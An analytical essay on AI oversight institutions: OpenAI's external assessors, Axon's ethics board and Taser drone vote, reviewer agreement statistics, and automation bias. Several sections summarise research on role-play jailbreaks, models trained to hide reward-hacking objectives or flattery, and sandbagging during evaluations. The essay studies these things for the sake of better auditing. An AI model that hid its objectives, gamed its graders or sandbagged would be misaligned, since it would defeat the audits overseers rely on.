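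By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). Robinson knew the review process well, but his account doesn't show how many colleagues agreed with him.

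Silence among staff does more damage than silence from one reviewer, because it hides the same fact from every reviewer. If staff were too afraid to report one danger in five, three independent reviewers who can each veto a run would catch about 78% of unsafe runs instead of 97%, which is no better than majority rule among reviewers who have all the evidence.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

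Outside assessors can also bring bad news to the reviewers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for using outside assessors. They have different employers and habits of thought, so their errors should be less correlated with those of the company's own staff.

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The three dismissed researchers urged the company to keep that promise. On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Some will work on preventing undesirable model behaviour and others on detecting it.

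Critics think the arrangement falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Employees who fear their managers are unlikely to speak on those terms.

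OpenAI responds that embedded assessment is new and has no established standards. The company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and says they can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The programme seems to go beyond earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it tested the model through a programming interface and received written answers to a questionnaire. But the critics are right about the promise, because someone who is not allowed to read internal messages or talk freely to colleagues does not have the access of an employee.

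OpenAI's control over publication also limits outside evaluators. METR did the June evaluation under a standard confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Anthropic held a similar power over METR's reviews. If the embedded assessors work on the same terms, OpenAI could keep a critical finding from the public.

OpenAI's training guidelines, as 华尔街见闻 reported them, call for auditors to have enough access to check the safety argument, and for the board's Safety and Security Committee to see that argument too. The auditors can't stop a training run themselves, but a senior reviewer who learned of a serious fault from them could stop the run before OpenAI had published anything.

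## Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone vote

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that could only advise, like OpenAI's outside assessors. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Less than three weeks later, after a school shooting, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools, and nine of the board's twelve members resigned.

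The nine members who resigned wrote the fullest account of the case, *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023). It gives the reasons on both sides, but the nine were parties to the dispute, and the three members who stayed did not sign it. Only eight people had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had voted for it. According to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, one who did was Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser in Chicago.

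### A year spent on a narrow question

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. A subcommittee did research, consulted Axon's staff and drafted recommendations. The full board considered the proposal for over a year.

The board limited its review to the use it found most persuasive, in which police face an armed person they cannot safely approach. Axon accepted this limit. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers in that position may use a gun instead. A drone could bring the Taser within range.

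The board first designed the safest trial it could, then voted on whether even that trial should go ahead. A human would have to decide on every shot, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon. The operator would be at the scene, normally with a clear view of the suspect. Local lawmakers would have to approve the trial, and police would publish a report after each use. This was sensible because it stopped opponents from winning by attacking a careless version and supporters from promising to fix the problems later.

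There was little evidence on whether Tasers lead police to use more force. Axon paid for a review of the research, and only three studies addressed cause and effect. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, and the use of firearms did not fall. In Britain, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but the researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of more severe force, but only in a training exercise. All three studies concerned ordinary Tasers, and ION, the proposed Taser drone, did not yet exist.

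### The reasons on each side

Police in the United States shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and all twelve members thought ION might save some of them. The four who voted yes believed the safeguards were strong enough to justify a trial in a few cities. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, said the board's former police chiefs supported the proposal, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022).

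The eight who voted no accepted that Axon was willing to build in safeguards, but doubted that police would respect them. Departments often fail to enforce their own policies, and the law frequently shields officers from liability. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and an officer fired by one agency may find work at another. A study in Florida found almost 1,100 such officers employed in an average year. So a trial at a well-run agency would reveal little about how later customers would behave.

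The board therefore disagreed mainly about whether a trial could be kept separate from the sales that might follow. A trial was a good way to get the missing evidence if Axon had to return to the board before selling ION more widely, but voting no at the start was safer if a successful trial would create demand that an advisory board could not resist. Axon then announced a much broader use without holding any trial, which supported the majority's view.

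The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Axon later estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings, but it did not share the analysis when asked, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The Chicago study is a reason for caution, although a drone might succeed where an ordinary Taser's range is too short.

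Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, told The Record that members stated their views in turn, debated and then voted. Nobody has published what the members thought before that meeting, so it is impossible to tell whether the discussion changed any minds.

### The plan Axon announced

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Late the following Tuesday, Friedman called an emergency meeting because an Axon employee had emailed him about a plan to offer Taser drones as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond and urged Axon not to announce the plan. Axon (2022) announced it on Thursday 2 June.

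| | Trial the board voted on | Plan Axon announced |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Avoid police gunfire when officers can't approach an armed person | Stop a mass shooter in less than 60 seconds |
| Place | A few cities | Schools and other buildings |
| Operator | An officer at the scene | A remote operator |
| Cameras | Video of each incident | Shared camera networks with human and AI monitoring |
| Timetable | A trial before any wider sale | Proof of concept in 2023, full system in 2024 |

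Axon disclosed in its press release that most of the board had advised against police use of Taser drones, and said it had asked the board to reconsider. Smith told Protocol that he had gone public to broaden the discussion, and stressed that the drone was still only an idea. But Axon had said in the press release that formal development had begun.

The former members say Axon broke a promise to consult them, which appears in the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon had promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, and it could fairly reply that it had launched nothing. But it had also promised the board a chance to weigh the pros and cons of any such technology the company was considering, and two days' notice of an announcement hardly gave the board that chance.

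On Sunday 5 June, after a board member had told Reuters that nine people were leaving the board, Smith said Axon was pausing the project (Al Arabiya, *Axon halts Taser drone work*, 2022). The nine published their reasons the next day in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They had known their role was "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but they had now lost faith in the company as a responsible partner.

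### Why the vote had so little bearing on schools

The board had rejected what it thought was the best use of a Taser drone, so its members might reasonably have expected to reject weaker uses too. Smith could answer that stopping a massacre is a stronger use, because the threat is more obvious and more lives are at stake. The board had discussed using the drones in schools only briefly and had never evaluated the idea, so it had no considered reply.

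A vote in favour would also have been a poor guide to the school plan. If three of the eight members who opposed the trial had supported it, it would have passed by seven to five. Axon could then have presented the school plan as an extension of a trial its ethics board had approved, even though that approval depended on safeguards designed for police at the scene.

Some of the most serious risks arise only in the broader plan. In the trial, officers would already know that they faced an armed person, whereas a system in schools would first have to detect one. If 10,000 schools installed the system and each had one false alarm every ten years, there would be 1,000 false alarms a year. If those schools suffered ten real attacks a year, 99% of alarms would be false. A human operator would presumably reject most of the false alarms, but a board that had studied only the police trial would not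 have asked how often the operator might be wrong.

The school plan also had practical problems that the trial did not. Attackers often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser from working. A drone also can't open a classroom door, so Axon suggested cutting openings in the doors.

The board's 2019 checklist for new products covered this kind of change in principle, since it included the danger of "mission creep", either gradually or in response to critical events. But the nine harms that Friedman and colleagues list from the ION deliberations do not include a sudden change of purpose by Axon itself. The board could have stated in its verdict that any other use needed a new review. This would not have bound Axon, but it would have made it clearer that the company was departing from the board's advice.

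### How the board was designed

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when it creates such a board. The right choices depend on what the board is for, so the paper does not recommend a single model. Four of the choices are directly relevant to the Axon case.

A company can appoint the first members of its ethics board itself or leave this to a separate formation committee, which Schuett and colleagues often prefer. Poor choices can destroy a board. Google shut down an AI advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. Axon picked its own first members, and the existing board approved later ones. As of 2019, Axon's board members could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two meetings, for a total of up to $15,000.

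Axon chose and paid the board's members, but this did not make them obedient, since two-thirds of them opposed a project that Friedman called one of Smith's dreams. It may have affected who joined the board, however. Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, some because they would have to sign confidentiality agreements. A coalition of such groups warned in 2018 that the board would lack legitimacy unless it gave a central role to people from heavily policed communities.

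**Voting rule.** Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too large a majority can bias a board towards inaction. Eight of the twelve members opposed the trial, which is 66.7%, just short of the 67% in the paper's example of a stricter rule. If the board had needed 67% to object, it would have issued no objection, but if it had needed 67% to approve, the trial would have fallen far short. Under a veto like the one OpenAI proposed for training runs, one opponent would have been enough to reject the trial.

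**Access to information.** Outside boards depend on what the company tells them, because members can't ask about a plan they don't know exists. The company may also withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents. Axon's board reported in 2019 that the company had never refused a request for information, although members had once learned about a product shortly before they were due to discuss it. The board had a year to consider ION and could question Axon's staff, but it had two days to consider the school plan.

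A company can sign a contract that makes an outside board's decisions binding, but Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse to give up that much power. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what may appear on Facebook and Instagram. Even with a binding contract, a company could still choose to break it and pay the penalty.

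A binding vote on ION might not have stopped the school plan either. The board had voted on a police trial, so Axon's lawyers could have argued that drones in schools were a different project. To rule out that argument, the contract would have had to cover all armed drones or require the board's consent before Axon developed any new use.

A board without binding powers can still publish its advice, and its members can resign. Axon announced its Taser drone plan despite the board's vote, but the resignations and public criticism led it to pause the plan within days. Resigning is a powerful protest, but members can do it only once, and at Axon it ended the board's influence over what the company did next.

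### Whether an advisory board is worth having

Smith had a serious argument for keeping the board advisory. Protocol reported him saying that its purpose was to bring in people sceptical of the police. If the board had power over the company, he would need to balance them with members more sympathetic to the police, which would defeat that purpose. Companies may also share early ideas more openly with advisers who cannot veto them. Axon's confidentiality agreements let members see products before the design was fixed, when changes are easiest.

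Outside knowledge did change some of Axon's products. The company agreed not to put face recognition in its body cameras. It also adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations for a licence-plate reader and dropped a tool for sending social media posts to the police, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, so agreeing to that advice required little change at the time. The licence-plate reader is better evidence of the board's influence, because Axon changed something it intended to sell.

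Advisory boards are also supposed to be quick, because they need no legal powers or formal hearings. Axon's board is weak evidence for this, since it spent more than a year reviewing one use of one product. It did respond to the school plan in about two days, but that response was only an objection.

The main argument against advisory boards is that a company can follow their advice when doing so is easy and ignore it when it matters most. The drone was Smith's own idea, which he had described in a 2019 book, and he went ahead despite the board's objections. Ryan Calo, a law professor who served on the board, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a backstop. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with the board, considered it a problem in itself that the public has to rely on companies to set up such boards.

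### What replaced the board

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, initially with eleven members in the United States and seven in Britain. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* describes the council as independent and says it reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led the council, and that neither its reports nor its operating principles were on the company's website.

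Axon has since published an annual report on the council's work. In 2024 it expanded this into a broader company report on responsible innovation and adopted a formal framework for developing products. Axon (2025) describes collaboration with the council as central to its work with communities. The council is therefore part of the company's routine, but its influence could be strong or weak. The old board's influence was easier to judge because its members published a split vote, the arguments on both sides and the company's response.

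Draft One, Axon's AI tool for writing police reports, shows why such a record would be useful. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that when a report contains an error or biased language, no record shows whether the officer or the AI introduced it. The council may have asked Axon to track this and lost the argument, or it may never have considered the problem. We can't tell which from the product's faults alone, and the two possibilities would lead to very different judgments of the council.

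Axon remained open to armed drones after the 2022 pause. In April 2023 it still saw a possible long-term role for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. By September 2023 it had no Taser drone for sale and would not say whether the new council was advising on one. Its wider drone business has kept growing. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) reported a $1.2 billion deal covering the United States and Canada.

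## Do separate red teams and expert panels reach the same verdict?

Axon had only one ethics board, so nobody can know whether twelve other people would also have voted against the drone trial. The same uncertainty applies to most reviews of AI systems, because companies usually put each question to one red team or one panel. In a few experiments, researchers have given the same material to several people or groups who worked separately. These reviewers generally agreed more often than they would have by chance, but competent groups still often reached opposite conclusions.

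### How thousands of attacks become one finding

A red team produces conversations, and someone has to turn them into a finding such as "this model is harder to misuse than the last one". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this with conversations in which 324 crowdworkers tried to make AI assistants say harmful things.

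Before each attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan. The worker then chatted with the assistant, usually for one to four turns, picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. A second AI model, trained on the workers' choices, scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers kept the worst score in each conversation. They logged 38,961 attacks. For 1,000 of them, three other people also read the transcript and rated the attack's success.

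When ratings conflict, a red team can average them, take the majority view, or ask the raters to agree on one label, which researchers call adjudication. It then has to summarise severity, and a summary such as an average can hide how harmful the worst replies are. Suppose one model gives a mildly bad reply, rated 1, to all of 100 attacks. Another gives a fully harmful reply, rated 4, to 25 attacks and a harmless one, rated 0, to the other 75. Both average 1, but most committees would worry more about the second model.

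At Anthropic, the finding depended on the measure. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size. Among models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack when scored on their worst replies. But this score was biased in favor of these models, because engineers had trained them to do well on it.

The workers also searched less widely than the total of 38,961 attacks suggests. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template with a few words changed. None of the workers tried to get harmful computer code. Anthropic's own staff, informally testing the same system, got harmful replies by asking it to play a malevolent character, an attack that doesn't appear in the workers' data.

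### Why 80% agreement can mean very little

Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 outputs as harmful or safe, and agree on 80. Whether that is impressive depends on how often they would have agreed by chance.

| | Half the outputs look harmful | Few outputs look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 40 | 1 |
| Both say safe | 40 | 79 |
| Only the first says harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says harmful | 10 | 10 |
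| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 80.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.02 |

In the last column, each reviewer calls 11 outputs harmful. If they had picked those 11 at random, both would say "harmful" for 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.2%, of outputs and "safe" for 0.89 × 0.89, or 79.2%. They would agree on 80.4% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters exceed that level:

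κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The reviewers in the last column agreed on only one of the 21 outputs that either of them considered harmful. Their raw agreement is high because most outputs were plainly safe.

Fleiss's kappa applies the same formula to three or more raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who agree on an output, averaged over all outputs. For example, if two of three raters say "harmful" and the third disagrees, one pair in three agrees. Chance agreement comes from all the raters' pooled ratings, so if 20% of them are "harmful", it is 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%.

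Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to distressed users agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but some of that agreement could be due to chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, depends here on the share of replies they considered desirable. It would be 0.42 to 0.54 if they considered half of the replies desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they considered 80% desirable. OpenAI called the reliability "fair" in its announcement but did not give this share.

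Kappa can also make raters look worse than they are. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an AI judge with human annotators on 100 counselling dialogues. They agreed on 78% to 87% of them, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The dialogues covered seven kinds of harm, so "harmful" was probably the usual answer, and a few disputed cases were enough to lower kappa. A committee should therefore ask for the counts behind either figure.

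### How often people agree that an output is harmful

Ganguli and colleagues found low agreement on whether an attack had succeeded. Agreement improved when they reduced the five-point scale to yes or no, and again when they left out the attacker's own rating.

Later studies have found both much higher and much lower agreement. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated replies to prompts with and without images, and the researchers discarded each person's ratings of replies to their own prompts. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two people judged replies in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health.

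| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | The attacker and three reviewers | Success of an attack, 0 to 4 | 0.32 (Fleiss's kappa) |
| Ganguli and colleagues | The three reviewers only | Success of an attack, yes or no | 0.55 (Fleiss's kappa) |
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | 17 participants | Harmfulness, five-point scale | 0.80 overall, 0.53 to 0.82 by model (Krippendorff's alpha) |
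| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | Two evaluators | Harmfulness | 0.66 to 0.98 by model and language (Cohen's kappa) |
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | Eight aspects of a reply, five-point scales | 0.09 to 0.30 (intraclass correlation) |

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and can count ratings that are close on a scale as smaller disagreements. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. Because these measures differ, the numbers in the last column are only roughly comparable.

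Differences in the task explain part of the range in agreement. In the African-language study, the two evaluators always agreed on whether a model had refused, and they disagreed about harm in only 32 of 720 English replies. The 17 raters most often disagreed about whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer, a distinction that hardly matters for safety.

Agreement also depends on which model is being judged. The 17 raters agreed least about Claude Sonnet 3.5 and most about GPT-4o. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight model releases, found generally strong agreement that varied between models. If a company measured its raters' reliability on last year's model, the figure may not hold for a newer one.

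The psychiatrists had a harder job because they were judging what good help looks like as well as what is dangerous. Although they had all practised with the same scoring guide in a 90-minute session, they disagreed most where mistakes could be most serious. Their scores differed from their average by about 0.60 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit disorder.

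Automated judges also disagree with each other. The three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) agreed only moderately to substantially, with kappas of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports much better agreement about violence and extremism than about "operational misuse", where the judges often gave the same label mainly because one label was so common.

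### When nobody has made a mistake

Some disagreements come from errors. A rater may skip a sentence, misunderstand the scale or click the wrong button, and will usually change the rating when someone points out the mistake. Other disagreements remain even when everyone reads carefully.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists to find out which kind of disagreement they had. The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply was clear enough about the AI's limits. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. The stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

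Neither had misread anything. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which represents neither standard, and a larger panel would only average incompatible standards more precisely. The company has to decide whether it wants such reminders, and then raters can easily check for them.

Whole groups of reviewers can also disagree with each other. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited American raters of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds to judge 350 conversations with a chatbot. After the researchers removed careless raters, 104 remained, each of whom had rated every conversation. An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The raters' majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in the other 4% it was the reverse.

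Adjudication can erase a group's view entirely. In a made-up example, a fifth of users belong to a group in which 80% find a certain reply harmful, while only 20% of other users do. Overall, 32% of users find it harmful, so a majority vote records the reply as safe. A random panel of five would still call it harmful about 19% of the time, but a panel of 500 almost never would. Adding raters therefore makes the official label more stable, but also makes it less likely to reflect the group's objection.

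One remedy is to report results by group alongside the overall label. Not every view is equally sound, though. The DICES raters also judged whether conversations contained misinformation, and a false claim about a vaccine remains false however many people in a group believe it. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences from noise. They removed 19 of the original 123 raters, partly for working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. But a sincere rater who is very strict might also give every conversation the same label.

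### Four teams and one hidden objective

Auditors must find faults that nobody has described, which is harder than rating outputs that someone has already found. To test whether people could do this, Marks and colleagues trained a language model in 2025 to pursue a secret objective. The objective was to get high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting their flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

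Marks and colleagues reported that three of the four teams found the model's objective. Those three could examine the model's internal weights and its training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model messages and read its answers.

Better access very plausibly helps, but four teams are too few to prove it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the fourth team. The experiment is better evidence that a model can have a hidden objective even when a team reports finding none. A company that had hired only the fourth team would not have known about the objective, and might have been reassured by the report.

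Researchers can't repeat such an experiment with the same people, because they now know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used one as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained each model not to reveal its behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58% with the best additional tool. These figures are generous, because a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, whereas a company would still have to work out which guess to act on.

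The agent's tools affected both how many faults it found and which ones. An extra tool that gave it summaries of conversations from an automated testing program lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%, but made it much better at detecting models that defer too much to users.

| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat only | Found with chat and summaries | Found by at least one of two chat-only audits | Found by at least one audit of each kind |
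|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs | 46% | 74% |
| A behaviour involving animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs | 99.6% | 97% |

The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that the audits succeed or fail independently. A company that chose the method with the better average would use only chat, and would usually miss the models that defer to users. Using two different audits would barely reduce its chance of catching the easy fault and would greatly improve its chance of catching the hard one. One clean audit also proves little, since the same agent with the same chat tools missed the deference in about three runs out of four.

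Every model in these two experiments had something to find, so auditors could not falsely accuse a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It judged one of the five models correctly, because it missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it caught the sandbagger it had missed but still got three of the five wrong, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

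One team and five models are too few to establish an error rate, and the red team had given the harmless models odd behaviors to mislead the investigators. But the result does count against trying to catch more faults by telling auditors to be more suspicious, since a committee would soon stop listening to auditors who accused every model.

### Two committees for the same paper

The closest large experiment on whole committees comes from academic publishing. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which each discussed the papers and recommended acceptance or rejection. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the one from 2021.

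| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Conflicting decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Conflicts expected if committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | About half |

These figures correspond to a kappa of just over 0.3 in both years. The 2021 rate makes the committees look slightly more consistent than they were, because it counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. They disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

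Agreement within a committee did not guarantee that the other committee would reach the same decision. For 24 papers in 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so either decision would have looked clear on its own.

Many of the conflicts were harmless. When the organisers showed senior reviewers what the other committee had decided, the reviewers said in 48% of responses that the paper was borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. But sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The conference eventually rejected four papers for fatal flaws after one committee had accepted them.

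NeurIPS reviewers were choosing roughly the best quarter of the papers, partly on taste. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in calibrated scores reflected opinions particular to one reviewer. A release committee that checks a model against a written standard should judge more consistently, if the standard is clear.

The ethics flags from 2021 are closer to a safety review. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics check. One set of committees flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common. They agreed on about 96% of the papers because both left nearly all of them unflagged. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only about 0.11. If a company sends only flagged cases to its safety specialists, the specialists' skill may matter less than who happened to read the case first.

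### How safety researchers judge each other's plans

Experienced safety researchers also disagree about which work is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of whether AI models can choose the better of two safety research proposals. For this, they needed to know which proposals experts preferred and how strongly other experts would agree.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in response to 45 questions. Four people scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

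The "expert label" on a pair of proposals is one researcher's preference. Baig and colleagues used it only if that researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

To see how often another person would agree with the label, they used scores from researchers who had judged the same proposals but had not discussed them with the person who set the label. In the 85 pairs they could check, the proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time. In the 50 pairs where one of these researchers had scored both proposals, it matched 83% of the time. With so few pairs, the 77% could easily be off by nine points in either direction.

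The 77% also applies only to clear cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After discussion alone, agreement across all levels of confidence was 49%. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, and these made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. A committee chair could therefore learn something by asking members how sure they are, but most of the time they will not be very sure.

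Lack of time may explain some of this. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal. Baig and colleagues also sorted the recorded disagreements by cause, with an AI model's help. About a third came from misreadings, confusing text or unfamiliarity with earlier work, and more time would probably have fixed many of those. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Some of those expectations will eventually prove right or wrong, but a committee usually has to decide before then.

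### What a second panel adds

Equally qualified panels might reach different verdicts on the same system. A second panel can help, even if it disagrees with the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that one system in ten is dangerous, and that two panels judge independently, each clearing 90% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones.

| Verdicts | Chance that the system is dangerous |
|---|---|
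| One panel clears it | 3.6% |
| Two panels clear it | 1.2% |
| One clears it and one objects | 21% |
| Two panels object | 84% |

A split verdict raises the estimated risk from 10% to 21%. If a company responded to one panel's objection by finding a second panel, then reported only the second panel's approval, it would present a 21% risk as 3.6%. The company should publish both verdicts, or at least decide before the first review what it will do if they conflict.

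The second row assumes that the panels' errors are uncorrelated. If the second panel always repeats the first panel's answer, the risk stays at 3.6% after the second approval. An outsider would see two favourable reports in either case.

Panels can agree because they share a bad rule. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain, and these committees would agree perfectly but be wrong. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 AI models rated the harmfulness of stereotypes, and their ratings had an average spread of 0.61 points, compared with 1.00 for human raters. The models may be more careful, or they may have learned similar habits from similar data, and we can't tell which from the spread alone.

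Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 with the papers' citations over the next seven years. They found no significant relation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but this pattern suggests that the reviewers were better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work, which comparing the two committees could not have shown.

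Safety panels seldom get even that much feedback. A company could partly make up for this by occasionally giving its panels a model with a planted defect and a harmless one, and recording how often they tell the two apart.

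## Groups that are advised by an AI

People who review AI systems often start from a judgment another machine has made, such as a score, a flag or a summary, and may accept it without enough checking. The evidence is mixed on whether committees reduce this automation bias by giving more people a chance to catch a mistake. In a flight simulator, adding a second person made no measurable difference, and groups of online workers followed a weak algorithm more often than individuals did. Panels of radiologists, however, seem to have trusted an AI too little.

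### Two people watching the same instruments

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. In the experiment, 48 students working alone and 48 pairs used a simplified flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target and press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

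The aid failed to announce an event six times. Students who relied on it did nothing, which Skitka calls an omission error. Six other times, the aid recommended a response that the instruments contradicted, and students who followed the recommendation made a commission error. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

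If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both will miss the same event about 10% of the time. Pairs would then have missed about 0.6 events out of six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large.

Another experiment in the NASA report suggests why the second person helped so little. Out of six events, students without an aid missed 0.18 on average, while students with an aid that failed to announce the events missed 2.44. The events were easy to see, but the students with the aid had largely stopped looking for them. If both members of a pair stop looking for the same reason, their errors are correlated, and the second person catches few of the events that the first one misses.

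People may also try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. In the simulator, only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot was also distracted by a set of 75 multiplication problems. A co-pilot with nothing else to do might have caught more.

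Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. This makes automation bias hard to correct, because relying on the aid is usually right.

### Groups that let an algorithm settle their disagreements

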